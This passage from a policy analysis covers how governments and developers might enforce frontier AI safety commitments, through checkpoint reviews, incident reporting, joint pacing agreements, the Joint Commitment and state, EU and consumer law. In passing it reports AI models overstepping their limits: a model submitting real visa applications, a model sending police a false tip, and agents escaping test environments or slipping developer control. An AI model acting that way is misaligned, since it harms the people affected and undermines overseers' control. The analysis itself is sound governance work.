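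Other developers will have noticed this. A company that expects officials to use export controls against it has a reason to fix dangerous models before sharing them, which is good, but also to share as little as possible. Clear rules about what happens after a bad test result would reduce this fear. The August framework does not appear to provide them, since according to Axios it does not clearly define a national security risk.

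### Sharing partly trained models

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg proposes sharing training checkpoints with the government for both "government use and review". The government would then start its work earlier, and the public would get the finished model at about the same time as it would without a review.

The main technical problem is that a checkpoint may be much less capable than the finished model. Early training mostly teaches a model to predict text, and developers later add much of its skill at using tools and completing long tasks. Small gains in reliability can matter a great deal for hacking, which often takes many steps. If an attack needs 20 successful steps, each independent of the others and with no retries, a model that completes each step 90 per cent of the time will finish about 12 per cent of attacks. At 97 per cent per step, it will finish about 54 per cent. Officials who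 tested the weaker version could easily conclude that they had plenty of time.

Governments could train a checkpoint further themselves, but they would need the computing power and a good idea of the developer's methods. This may be why, at the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible, the opposite of what Zuckerberg proposed a few days later.

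A checkpoint may also lack the finished model's safeguards, in which case officials cannot test the refusals and filters that most release criteria depend on. The missing safeguards matter little for measuring dangerous abilities, since CAISI already asks for unprotected versions. However, anyone who stole the government's copy would get a model that refused very little.

The argument for sharing checkpoints is strongest when flaws take a long time to fix. After someone finds a flaw in the software that runs water plants, the supplier has to write a patch and hundreds of operators have to install it without interrupting the water supply. A month may well be too short for this. The executive order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, so the government has somewhere to report flaws found with an early model.

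Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished model could find 1,000 serious security flaws. If officials get it 30 days before release, they learn about all 1,000, but operators repair only 30 per cent in time, leaving 700 open. If officials get a checkpoint four months before release, it finds only 700 of the flaws, but operators repair 80 per cent of those, leaving 440 open. The checkpoint is more useful in this case, even though it is a weaker model. If it could find only 300 of the flaws, however, 760 would remain open, and the later review would be better. The value of a checkpoint depends on how much of the model's hacking skill develops late in training, which developers know better than the government does. A developer can also share both versions.

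Early access would also give the state an advantage over everyone else. Zuckerberg accepts this when he writes that the government should have "potentially some period of advantage in using advanced systems". This is in tension with his warnings about concentrated power, but he thinks his arrangement avoids an imbalance because the public would get the models soon afterwards.

But a few months can be enough to find flaws and keep them secret. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it can either help fix a flaw or use it to attack. It kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and told the company only after its tool for exploiting the flaw had apparently been stolen. Hackers published the tool in 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry attack, which used it, disrupted British hospitals. A checkpoint agreement could require officials to disclose the flaws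 they find within a fixed time, with narrow exceptions. Zuckerberg proposes no such limit.

The proposal is a fairly weak restriction on Meta. If Meta handed over a model's weights, it could not take that copy back, but it could choose which checkpoint to send and decline to share the next one. Zuckerberg also does not propose giving officials any power over Meta's release if they dislike what they find.

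### An agency that could block a release

Pielemeier and colleagues describe Anthropic's proposal for a new government agency that could test frontier models and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Google prefers an industry-funded body, supervised by the government, to which developers would certify their own models. OpenAI would strengthen CAISI but does not address whether the center should be able to block a release.

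During the dispute over its own suspended models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Such a process would replace the kind of action taken against Anthropic's models.

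An agency of this kind would make release criteria much harder to escape. A developer can rewrite its own safety framework, and Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, but neither could overrule the agency. Lobbying would become the easiest way to avoid the criteria. The change from 90 compulsory days to 30 voluntary ones took less than two weeks, so lobbying may not be difficult, though Congress would find a statute harder to change than a draft order.

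Zuckerberg's main objection is delay. A 30-day review would use up half of a two-month lead over a rival that did not face one. If all American labs faced the same review, they would lose ground only to foreign competitors. He thinks that could be worse than most of the harms a delay would prevent. Anthropic's proposal implies that the delay is worth it for a catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg and Anthropic disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how close foreign labs are, and neither company can settle those questions with its own tests.

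Officials could also misuse the power, for instance to favour a friendly company or to demand changes unrelated to safety. Published criteria, written reasons and quick court appeals would make this harder. An agency with poor technical staff might approve a dangerous model, and the developer could then cite the approval in its defence.

The two proposals are compatible. An agency could use checkpoints to prepare its tests and begin repairs while training continued, then check the finished model and its safeguards in perhaps a week. That would avoid most of the delay Zuckerberg fears without leaving the decision entirely to the developer.

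### Internal use and incident reports

Pre-release reviews miss models that a developer uses internally and does not plan to release soon. Under the executive order, a developer may ask about a model still under development but does not have to. Apart from reports required by laws such as California's, officials learn about internal use mainly from what companies choose to tell them.

Governments often learn about problems from incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice form failed to load. Another Anthropic model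 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded on 9 October that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote in a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They did not mention a penalty, a means of enforcement or a statute, although they referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Trump had endorsed a voluntary system of industry oversight only weeks earlier.

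A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that by 30 November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. Their discretion matters because a report is only as complete as the company's own investigation. Anthropic discovered the May visa application in late September, so it could not have reported the event until more than four months afterwards.

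Fear of punishment can make developers report incidents later and in less detail. On the day Anthropic volunteered information about its incidents, the task force's statement described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. The task force seems to have recognised the problem since. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for developers that report critical incidents. This protection should probably cover the report but not the underlying conduct, because otherwise a developer could excuse almost any carelessness by disclosing it promptly.

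A good report can also prevent an incident at another company. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the recent testing failures to faulty test environments that long-established security standards could have prevented, and argues that Congress could create a reporting system. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that reports are not enough without independent investigations. For example, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation.

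### When an informed official makes a promise credible

Officials who see a model are more likely than the public to notice that its developer has broken a safety promise. This deters the developer only if the officials then act or tell someone who can. If officials noticed nine in ten hidden breaches but acted on or published only one in ten of those, a hidden breach would have a 9 per cent chance of leading to action or publication.

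Secret findings can still make people safer. A developer may quietly fix a flaw, as OpenAI did, and a water company may install a patch without knowing which model found the problem. But secret findings give customers, rival labs and legislators no more reason to believe the developer's promises, and these groups might never learn of it if the company released a model against CAISI's advice.

The government's independence is also in doubt when it wants to use the models itself. A defence department that is waiting for a better hacking model has a reason to hurry its release and to keep quiet about defects in a supplier's product. The choice of a Pentagon research official to design incident reporting raises this concern, although he also has a strong interest in knowing when models misbehave. Large customers have some power over a developer because they can refuse to buy. They are likely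 to use it when failures affect their own work, but less so when the risks fall on other people. Altman has suggested giving the government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, a proposal that VandeHei and Allen describe as preliminary. Officials would then be reviewing models whose delay could lower the value of a public investment.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that the public should not have to accept AI systems entirely on "institutional faith". Officials could provide some evidence without revealing classified tests. For each major release, CAISI could publish the date it received the model, whether it tested the final version with its safeguards, and whether it advised a delay. A developer could still ignore that advice, but the public would be able to see that it had.

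## Commitments that several developers make together

A developer that restrains itself alone may lose customers to a rival. Anthropic gave roughly this reason when it dropped its pledge to stop training at a certain threshold, and Zuckerberg proposed sharing checkpoints only if all the leading labs did so. If every leading developer accepts the same restriction, none falls behind the others by keeping it. But each needs some reason to believe the others are keeping it too.

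### Two companies with a model ready to ship

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that they could ship now or hold back for three months of safety work. The table gives invented payoffs, where higher is better.

| | B waits | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A ships | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Each company would rather they both wait (6 each) than both ship (3 each). But if B waits, A gets 8 by shipping and only 6 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 3 by shipping and only 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by shipping whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both ship and get 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to wait whatever B does, B can ship and get 8, which leaves A with 1 instead of 3.

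The real payoffs may differ from those in the table, because a serious accident at one developer could bring lawsuits and regulation on all of them. If that risk cut the payoff from shipping alone from 8 to 5, each company would prefer to wait as long as it expected the other to wait. They would then need only reassurance, which a public signing ceremony might provide. But if a two-month lead is as valuable as Zuckerberg thinks, the table is probably closer to the truth.

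### "We will if they do"

A could instead promise to wait for as long as B waits. If A can see what B is doing and respond at once, B can no longer get 8. Both get 6 if B waits and 3 if B ships, because A then ships too.

President Kennedy made a promise of this kind in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on the inspections needed to verify a ban.

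AI companies would have a similar problem. Let p be the chance that A notices B's preparations in time to ship as well. If B cheats, it can expect 3p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 5p, which is less than 6 only if p is above 0.4. If the payoff from shipping alone rose from 8 to 15, p would have to be above 0.75. So a more valuable lead requires better monitoring, even if neither company has become less trustworthy.

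False alarms matter as much as missed breaches. Suppose there is a chance q that A wrongly concludes B is about to ship, and ships first. B, which was waiting honestly, is left with 1. It can now expect 6 − 5q from waiting and 8 − 5p from cheating, so it waits only if

$$p - q > 0.4$$

B has a reason to keep its word if A would catch 70 per cent of real breaches and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, but not if rumours push the false alarm rate to 40 per cent.

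The wording of the condition also determines what a developer must do when it is unsure how close its competitors are. One of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model. Such evidence is hard to get because rivals hide their work, so Anthropic would be free to continue in most cases of doubt. A promise to delay until there is clear evidence that a competitor is about to ship would instead require delay when in doubt, and would be much easier for a rival to exploit.

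### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. The text fills one page, and the signatures another. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. (The White House's December statement names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI.)

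Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both have published safety frameworks. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December Microsoft joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google in another pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. Because each pledge has different signers, customers may struggle to remember which developers have promised what.

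The Joint Commitment has four parts, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

- Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
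- An internal team will check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee the arrangement and receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the language on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

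The design resembles the one banks use, in which a risk team checks the traders, auditors check the risk team, and all of them report to the board. Its two strengths are that it covers training, which most release criteria do not, and that it gives directors a source of information other than the executives who want to launch.

The external auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as planned. A model's escape would not clearly be a breach either, because the company has promised to have controls and could say that it had them at the time.

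None of the four parts restricts when a company may release a model or how fast it may develop the next one. A and B in the table could both keep every commitment and both release their models tomorrow. The audits could help with a later agreement to wait if they showed each company what its rival was doing, but under the Joint Commitment the auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival learns nothing from them.

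The commitments also require fairly little change from the signers. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, already had board committees for safety. Their willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a restriction that made them lose a lead.

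### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the agreement was morally binding and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* adds that the text mentions no repercussions for companies that don't comply, that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, and that they don't have to publish the findings.

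The signers may nevertheless have more to lose than the text implies. The government used export controls against Anthropic in June, and a company that embarrassed the president by ignoring a document he had signed might expect similar treatment. But that threat depends on the president's opinion of the company, so one he favoured could probably break the agreement safely, while one he disliked might suffer even if it complied.

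The people involved also disagree about how much the joint commitment achieves. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as an accomplishment in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as in many ways a positive step that left other governance questions unanswered.

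### The December dates

The September text contained no deadlines. At a meeting on 15 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

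On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed dates with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company has undertaken | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can overrule anyone |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor can see, and when it must finish |
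| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How high the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet and judge whether the company is complying | What happens if the meeting does not take place, or goes badly |

These dates are an improvement, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Meta may have the most to do, since Zuckerberg's August essay did not mention external audits. OpenAI and Anthropic already use outside assessors and might meet that deadline without hiring anyone new.

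According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" having minimum standards by the end of January but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting by then. No date is set for finishing an audit, so the directors could meet in January to review compliance before any auditor has reported. They would then have to rely on management's account, which the external auditor was supposed to prevent.

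The agreement would be much easier to check if the companies set a date for the first audit reports, published at least the auditor's conclusions, and agreed that any company missing a date must say so publicly within a week. A penalty would be harder to agree on, but they could start with a modest one, such as paying for a second auditor whom the other signers choose.

Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that the lack of a penalty matters. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a joint programme of safety and environmental principles that at first had no outside inspection or real sanctions. The management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. One explanation is that membership gave weak performers a good reputation while requiring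 little of them. AI developers are under closer public scrutiny than chemical plants were, so the comparison may be too pessimistic.

### A shared inspector or a shared standard

FARO, the industry-funded and government-supervised certification body that Google proposes, could help with the monitoring problem in the table. A and B do not want to open their laboratories to each other, but both might open them to a third party that told each only whether the other was complying. FARO would also know more than either company about how often apparent breaches turn out to be innocent, so it could reduce q as well as raise p.

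The weak point is that developers certify their own models. A body that only collected their certificates would learn little that the companies did not want it to know. A stronger version would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. FINRA's staff inspect firms, it can fine or expel them, and the federal securities regulator approves its rules. Brokers generally cannot leave because the law requires firms that deal with the public to belong. If developers could leave FARO freely, one that couldn't get a certificate would find it easiest to resign.

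After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded a tougher body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, though no law required them to join. It inspects and grades every plant. In 1988, after federal regulators had closed a Philadelphia Electric plant because operators were sleeping on duty, the institute's president sent the company's directors a severe criticism of its management. The company's two top executives soon left. The institute had this influence partly because the companies believed that another accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere, and partly because a regulator that could close plants backed it. AI developers share some of this fear about their own industry, but no American regulator has comparable power over them.

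On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed standards that developers would share. Companies now measure biological risk against different baselines, such as the tools available in 2021 or a world without generative AI, so one developer can seldom show that another has released a model that fails a test they both accept. A common test would make an open breach easier to recognise. Shared standards would also be harder to revise, because one company could not quietly rewrite them on its own.

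The developers could still loosen a shared standard together, and they might all want to at the same time, for instance if a foreign rival caught up. A standard that needs everyone's agreement may also be only as strict as the least careful signer will accept, so it would work better as a minimum that any company could exceed. According to Deutscher, the start-up AIUC had already published a framework for AI safety audits with input from several prominent AI companies, but publishing a framework does not oblige anyone to use it.

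### Pacing the frontier

Amodei, in his call to pace the frontier, comes closest to asking companies A and B to wait, voluntarily or under compulsion, until safety work has caught up. Before the September meeting, several other executives had also suggested slowing down, but the document they signed does not mention pace. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

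Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models without knowing what its rivals will do, and it could lose a lot if they release theirs. But it can end the pause whenever it likes, so the pause can serve as an opening offer, as Kennedy's pause in atmospheric nuclear testing did. The offer would work better if Anthropic stated what it wanted the other developers to do in return and by when.

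A pact limited to public releases would be fairly easy to monitor, because everyone can see a release on the day it happens. Training and internal deployment are harder to monitor, much as underground nuclear tests are harder to detect than atmospheric ones. Outsiders can see a data centre and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't tell whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. If developers agreed only to delay releases, they could keep using their best models to speed up their own research, and the models they eventually released might be further ahead of the available safeguards than before.

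Embedded assessors could close part of that gap. If every signer admitted assessors with access as wide as METR's at Anthropic and let them report to the other signers, they could confirm that a company had not started a forbidden training run. But the companies would then be sharing information about when their products will be ready, which competition lawyers advise rivals never to share.

### When rivals agree to wait

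American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers agree to delay their models, customers have to wait for a better product and may pay more for the old one, as they would under a cartel.

Good intentions do not excuse an agreement that restrains competition. A society of engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that a private group could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was the danger. The case for pacing is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument. Having the president at a signing would not solve the problem, because informal encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law.

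Companies can also use joint safety work as cover for doing less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement on pollution-control research to delay installing pollution controls, so that none would have to go first. The carmakers settled the case without admitting that they had done this.

The antitrust risk varies a good deal between the proposals. Courts are usually more tolerant of common safety standards and tests, which can help customers compare products, than of agreed launch dates. Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that officials have approved and supervise, as makers of medical supplies did during the Covid pandemic. A developer that pauses by its own decision, as Anthropic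 did, has made no agreement with other companies. The strongest reply to the antitrust objection is to have the government impose the delay, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but the delay would then no longer be a commitment the developers made themselves.

### Developers and citizens outside the room

A group of leading companies might write standards that suit them and burden everyone else. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, Google could easily pay for it, but a developer with a budget of $50 million would spend a tenth of it. Established firms have used standards against competitors before. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 new members to a fire-safety association to vote against approving plastic conduit at its meeting. The proposal failed by four votes, and the maker of the plastic conduit later won damages. AI developers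 could reduce this risk by applying the most expensive requirements only to the most capable models and by giving smaller companies, customers and independent researchers votes on the standards.

Foreign developers are harder to deal with, because all six signers of the Joint Commitment are American and an agreement among them does nothing to slow a company in China. Zuckerberg's argument against delay fully applies here. But the signers can still wait for part of their lead. If they were six months ahead of everyone else, they could all hold back for three months and remain three months ahead. This works only once or twice, and only if they know how large the lead is. Over a longer period, a pacing agreement would need foreign members and a way to check on them.

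The public had no vote on the Joint Commitment, which a president and six executives agreed on at a White House meeting. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, objected that Americans bear the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions, and that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and changing the dynamics of the race. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that a new campaign, Team Human, demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

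Defenders of a voluntary agreement can point out that Congress has not offered an alternative. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the technology had overtaken an earlier congressional report and that consensus was hard to reach. A voluntary agreement can start within weeks, and legislators can copy whatever works. That is a fair argument for starting with one, but not for excluding the public from the work that follows. The companies, which have promised to meet regularly on standards, could publish each draft and answer comments before adopting it.

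## Who can enforce a commitment in law

The Joint Commitment sets no penalty, but a developer that breaks a safety promise may face a claim under ordinary law. Whether the claim succeeds depends largely on who can bring it and what they would have to prove.

Suppose a developer commits in its published framework not to release a model that gives unsafe answers to more than 5 per cent of a set of questions about biological weapons. Its newest model gives unsafe answers to 12 per cent of them. The developer releases it anyway and says nothing about the result.

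xAI came close to this in 2025. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company published a rule in August against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. At the time, no American law required a developer to follow its own framework.

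### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required this since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the example, the developer broke the law when it released the model. Nobody has to prove that the model hurt anyone or that the executives meant to break their rule.

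The developer's silence is probably another breach. The developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results by the time it releases the model, and a report without the 12 per cent figure would be incomplete. If the developer wrote that the model had met all its criteria, it would also be making a false statement. The Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but executives who had seen the result could hardly use that defence.

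Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) shows the same limit in the current code. The Act does not specify how to count violations, and its penalty section does not authorize the attorney general to force the model's withdrawal.

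The attorney general would probably learn of the result from an employee. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a suspected breach to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A marketing employee who saw the test result would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That law is more useful now that breaking a safety framework is illegal.

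The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Releasing a model that fails a test is not such an incident. Most of the definitions require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

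Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that these definitions left out the attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the narrower coverage a mistake. OpenAI has also argued that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. In February it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against hacking. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune (2026)). In September the watchdog alleged at least three more violations. OpenAI had promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control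 (Forlini (2026)). It then released preview and final versions of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing tiers for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and it had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework. The attorney general has not announced a penalty under SB 53 for any of these releases.

OpenAI's two frameworks show how a developer can limit the effect of the law. The duty to comply covers only the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches critical capability in certain fields. If OpenAI broke only the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general could not easily use the duty to comply against it, though a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic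 risk would still be illegal.

Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that California's law, by design, lets companies devise their own practices and gives officials ways to check them, partly to gather evidence for later policy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to [the companies] to choose what the rules are".

### New York, the European Union and federal pre-emption

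New York's RAISE Act would treat the example in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The legislature's original version would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own framework allowed. The amended law instead requires developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has used it against a developer. Illinois has enacted a law with similar duties, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

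Congress could override all three. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law that would displace these three. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that if Congress removed the state laws before a federal system could operate, developers would for a time have no enforceable duty to follow their frameworks.

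The European Union's rules, by contrast, apply regardless of what the developer promised. Under the AI Act, a company that offers one of the most capable models in Europe must assess and reduce the model's systemic (large-scale) risks. The European Commission could ask our developer for its test results or run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act intentionally or negligently. The 12 per cent result would be strong evidence, but the Commission would still have to argue that releasing such a model was inadequate risk management.

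Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer under scrutiny offers to take particular safety measures, the Commission can make that voluntary promise legally binding. The Commission has not announced any fines under these powers.

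### Misleading the public

American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive statements in business. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Our developer may have meant to follow its 5 per cent rule when it published the rule. But if it leaves the rule on its website after releasing the model, customers will reasonably assume that the model passed.

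The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first obtains an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, now Meta, settled charges over broken privacy promises and accepted an order in 2012. In 2019, years after the original promises, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

States can act faster. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the attorney general need not prove that anyone relied on the statement. An ordinary customer can sue under the same law only after losing money or property. According to Not For Private Gain, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for alleged deceptive practices.

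California's case against OpenAI is closer to the example. In August, the state announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. It demanded evidence at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026), the state sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

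The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. The title page cites the unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. It does not cite SB 53. A nuisance claim doesn't require a broken promise, so the wording of OpenAI's commitments cannot defeat it, and the court could order OpenAI to remove the danger.

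The complaint also suggests that evidence is hard to get, even for an official who can demand it. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, a prosecutor seeking one unpublished score could face a long delay.

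### Misleading investors

Meta has been listed since 2012 and Anthropic since November 2026, so investors in both can sue over misleading statements. In an ordinary fraud claim, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can bring its own case without showing that investors lost money.

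The developer's silence would help it, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an omission can be this kind of fraud only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Investors would therefore point to the published 5 per cent rule, or to a line in the annual report about careful testing before release.

Anthropic faces more legal risk because it has just sold shares to the public. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The statutory protection for forecasts also doesn't cover initial public offerings, though courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings.

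Courts have considered warnings that describe a past event as a possibility. Facebook told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a similar claim. Anthropic's lawyers may have had the Facebook case in mind when the company changed its filing in November to disclose that it had already been late to notice an acceleration in its research.

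However, investors may have no loss to claim for. An early release could raise the share price, which would fall only if the public learned of the failed test and cared about it. No court seems to have decided a securities case against an AI developer for breaking its safety framework.

### Customers and shareholders

A customer could sue for breach of contract if the 5 per cent rule were part of the contract, but it usually isn't. A developer's terms of service typically state that they are the whole agreement, which excludes anything on the safety pages of its website. Even if the rule were a term, the customer would have to show a loss, and one who received a powerful model two months early may have gained from the breach. Consumer terms also tend to limit the developer's liability to a small sum, often about what the customer has paid over the past year.

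Large customers can negotiate better terms. A hospital group, for example, could require the developer to certify that each model complies with the rule, with a right to cancel and recover its fees if the certificate is false. The contract would still protect only the hospital group, not the general public.

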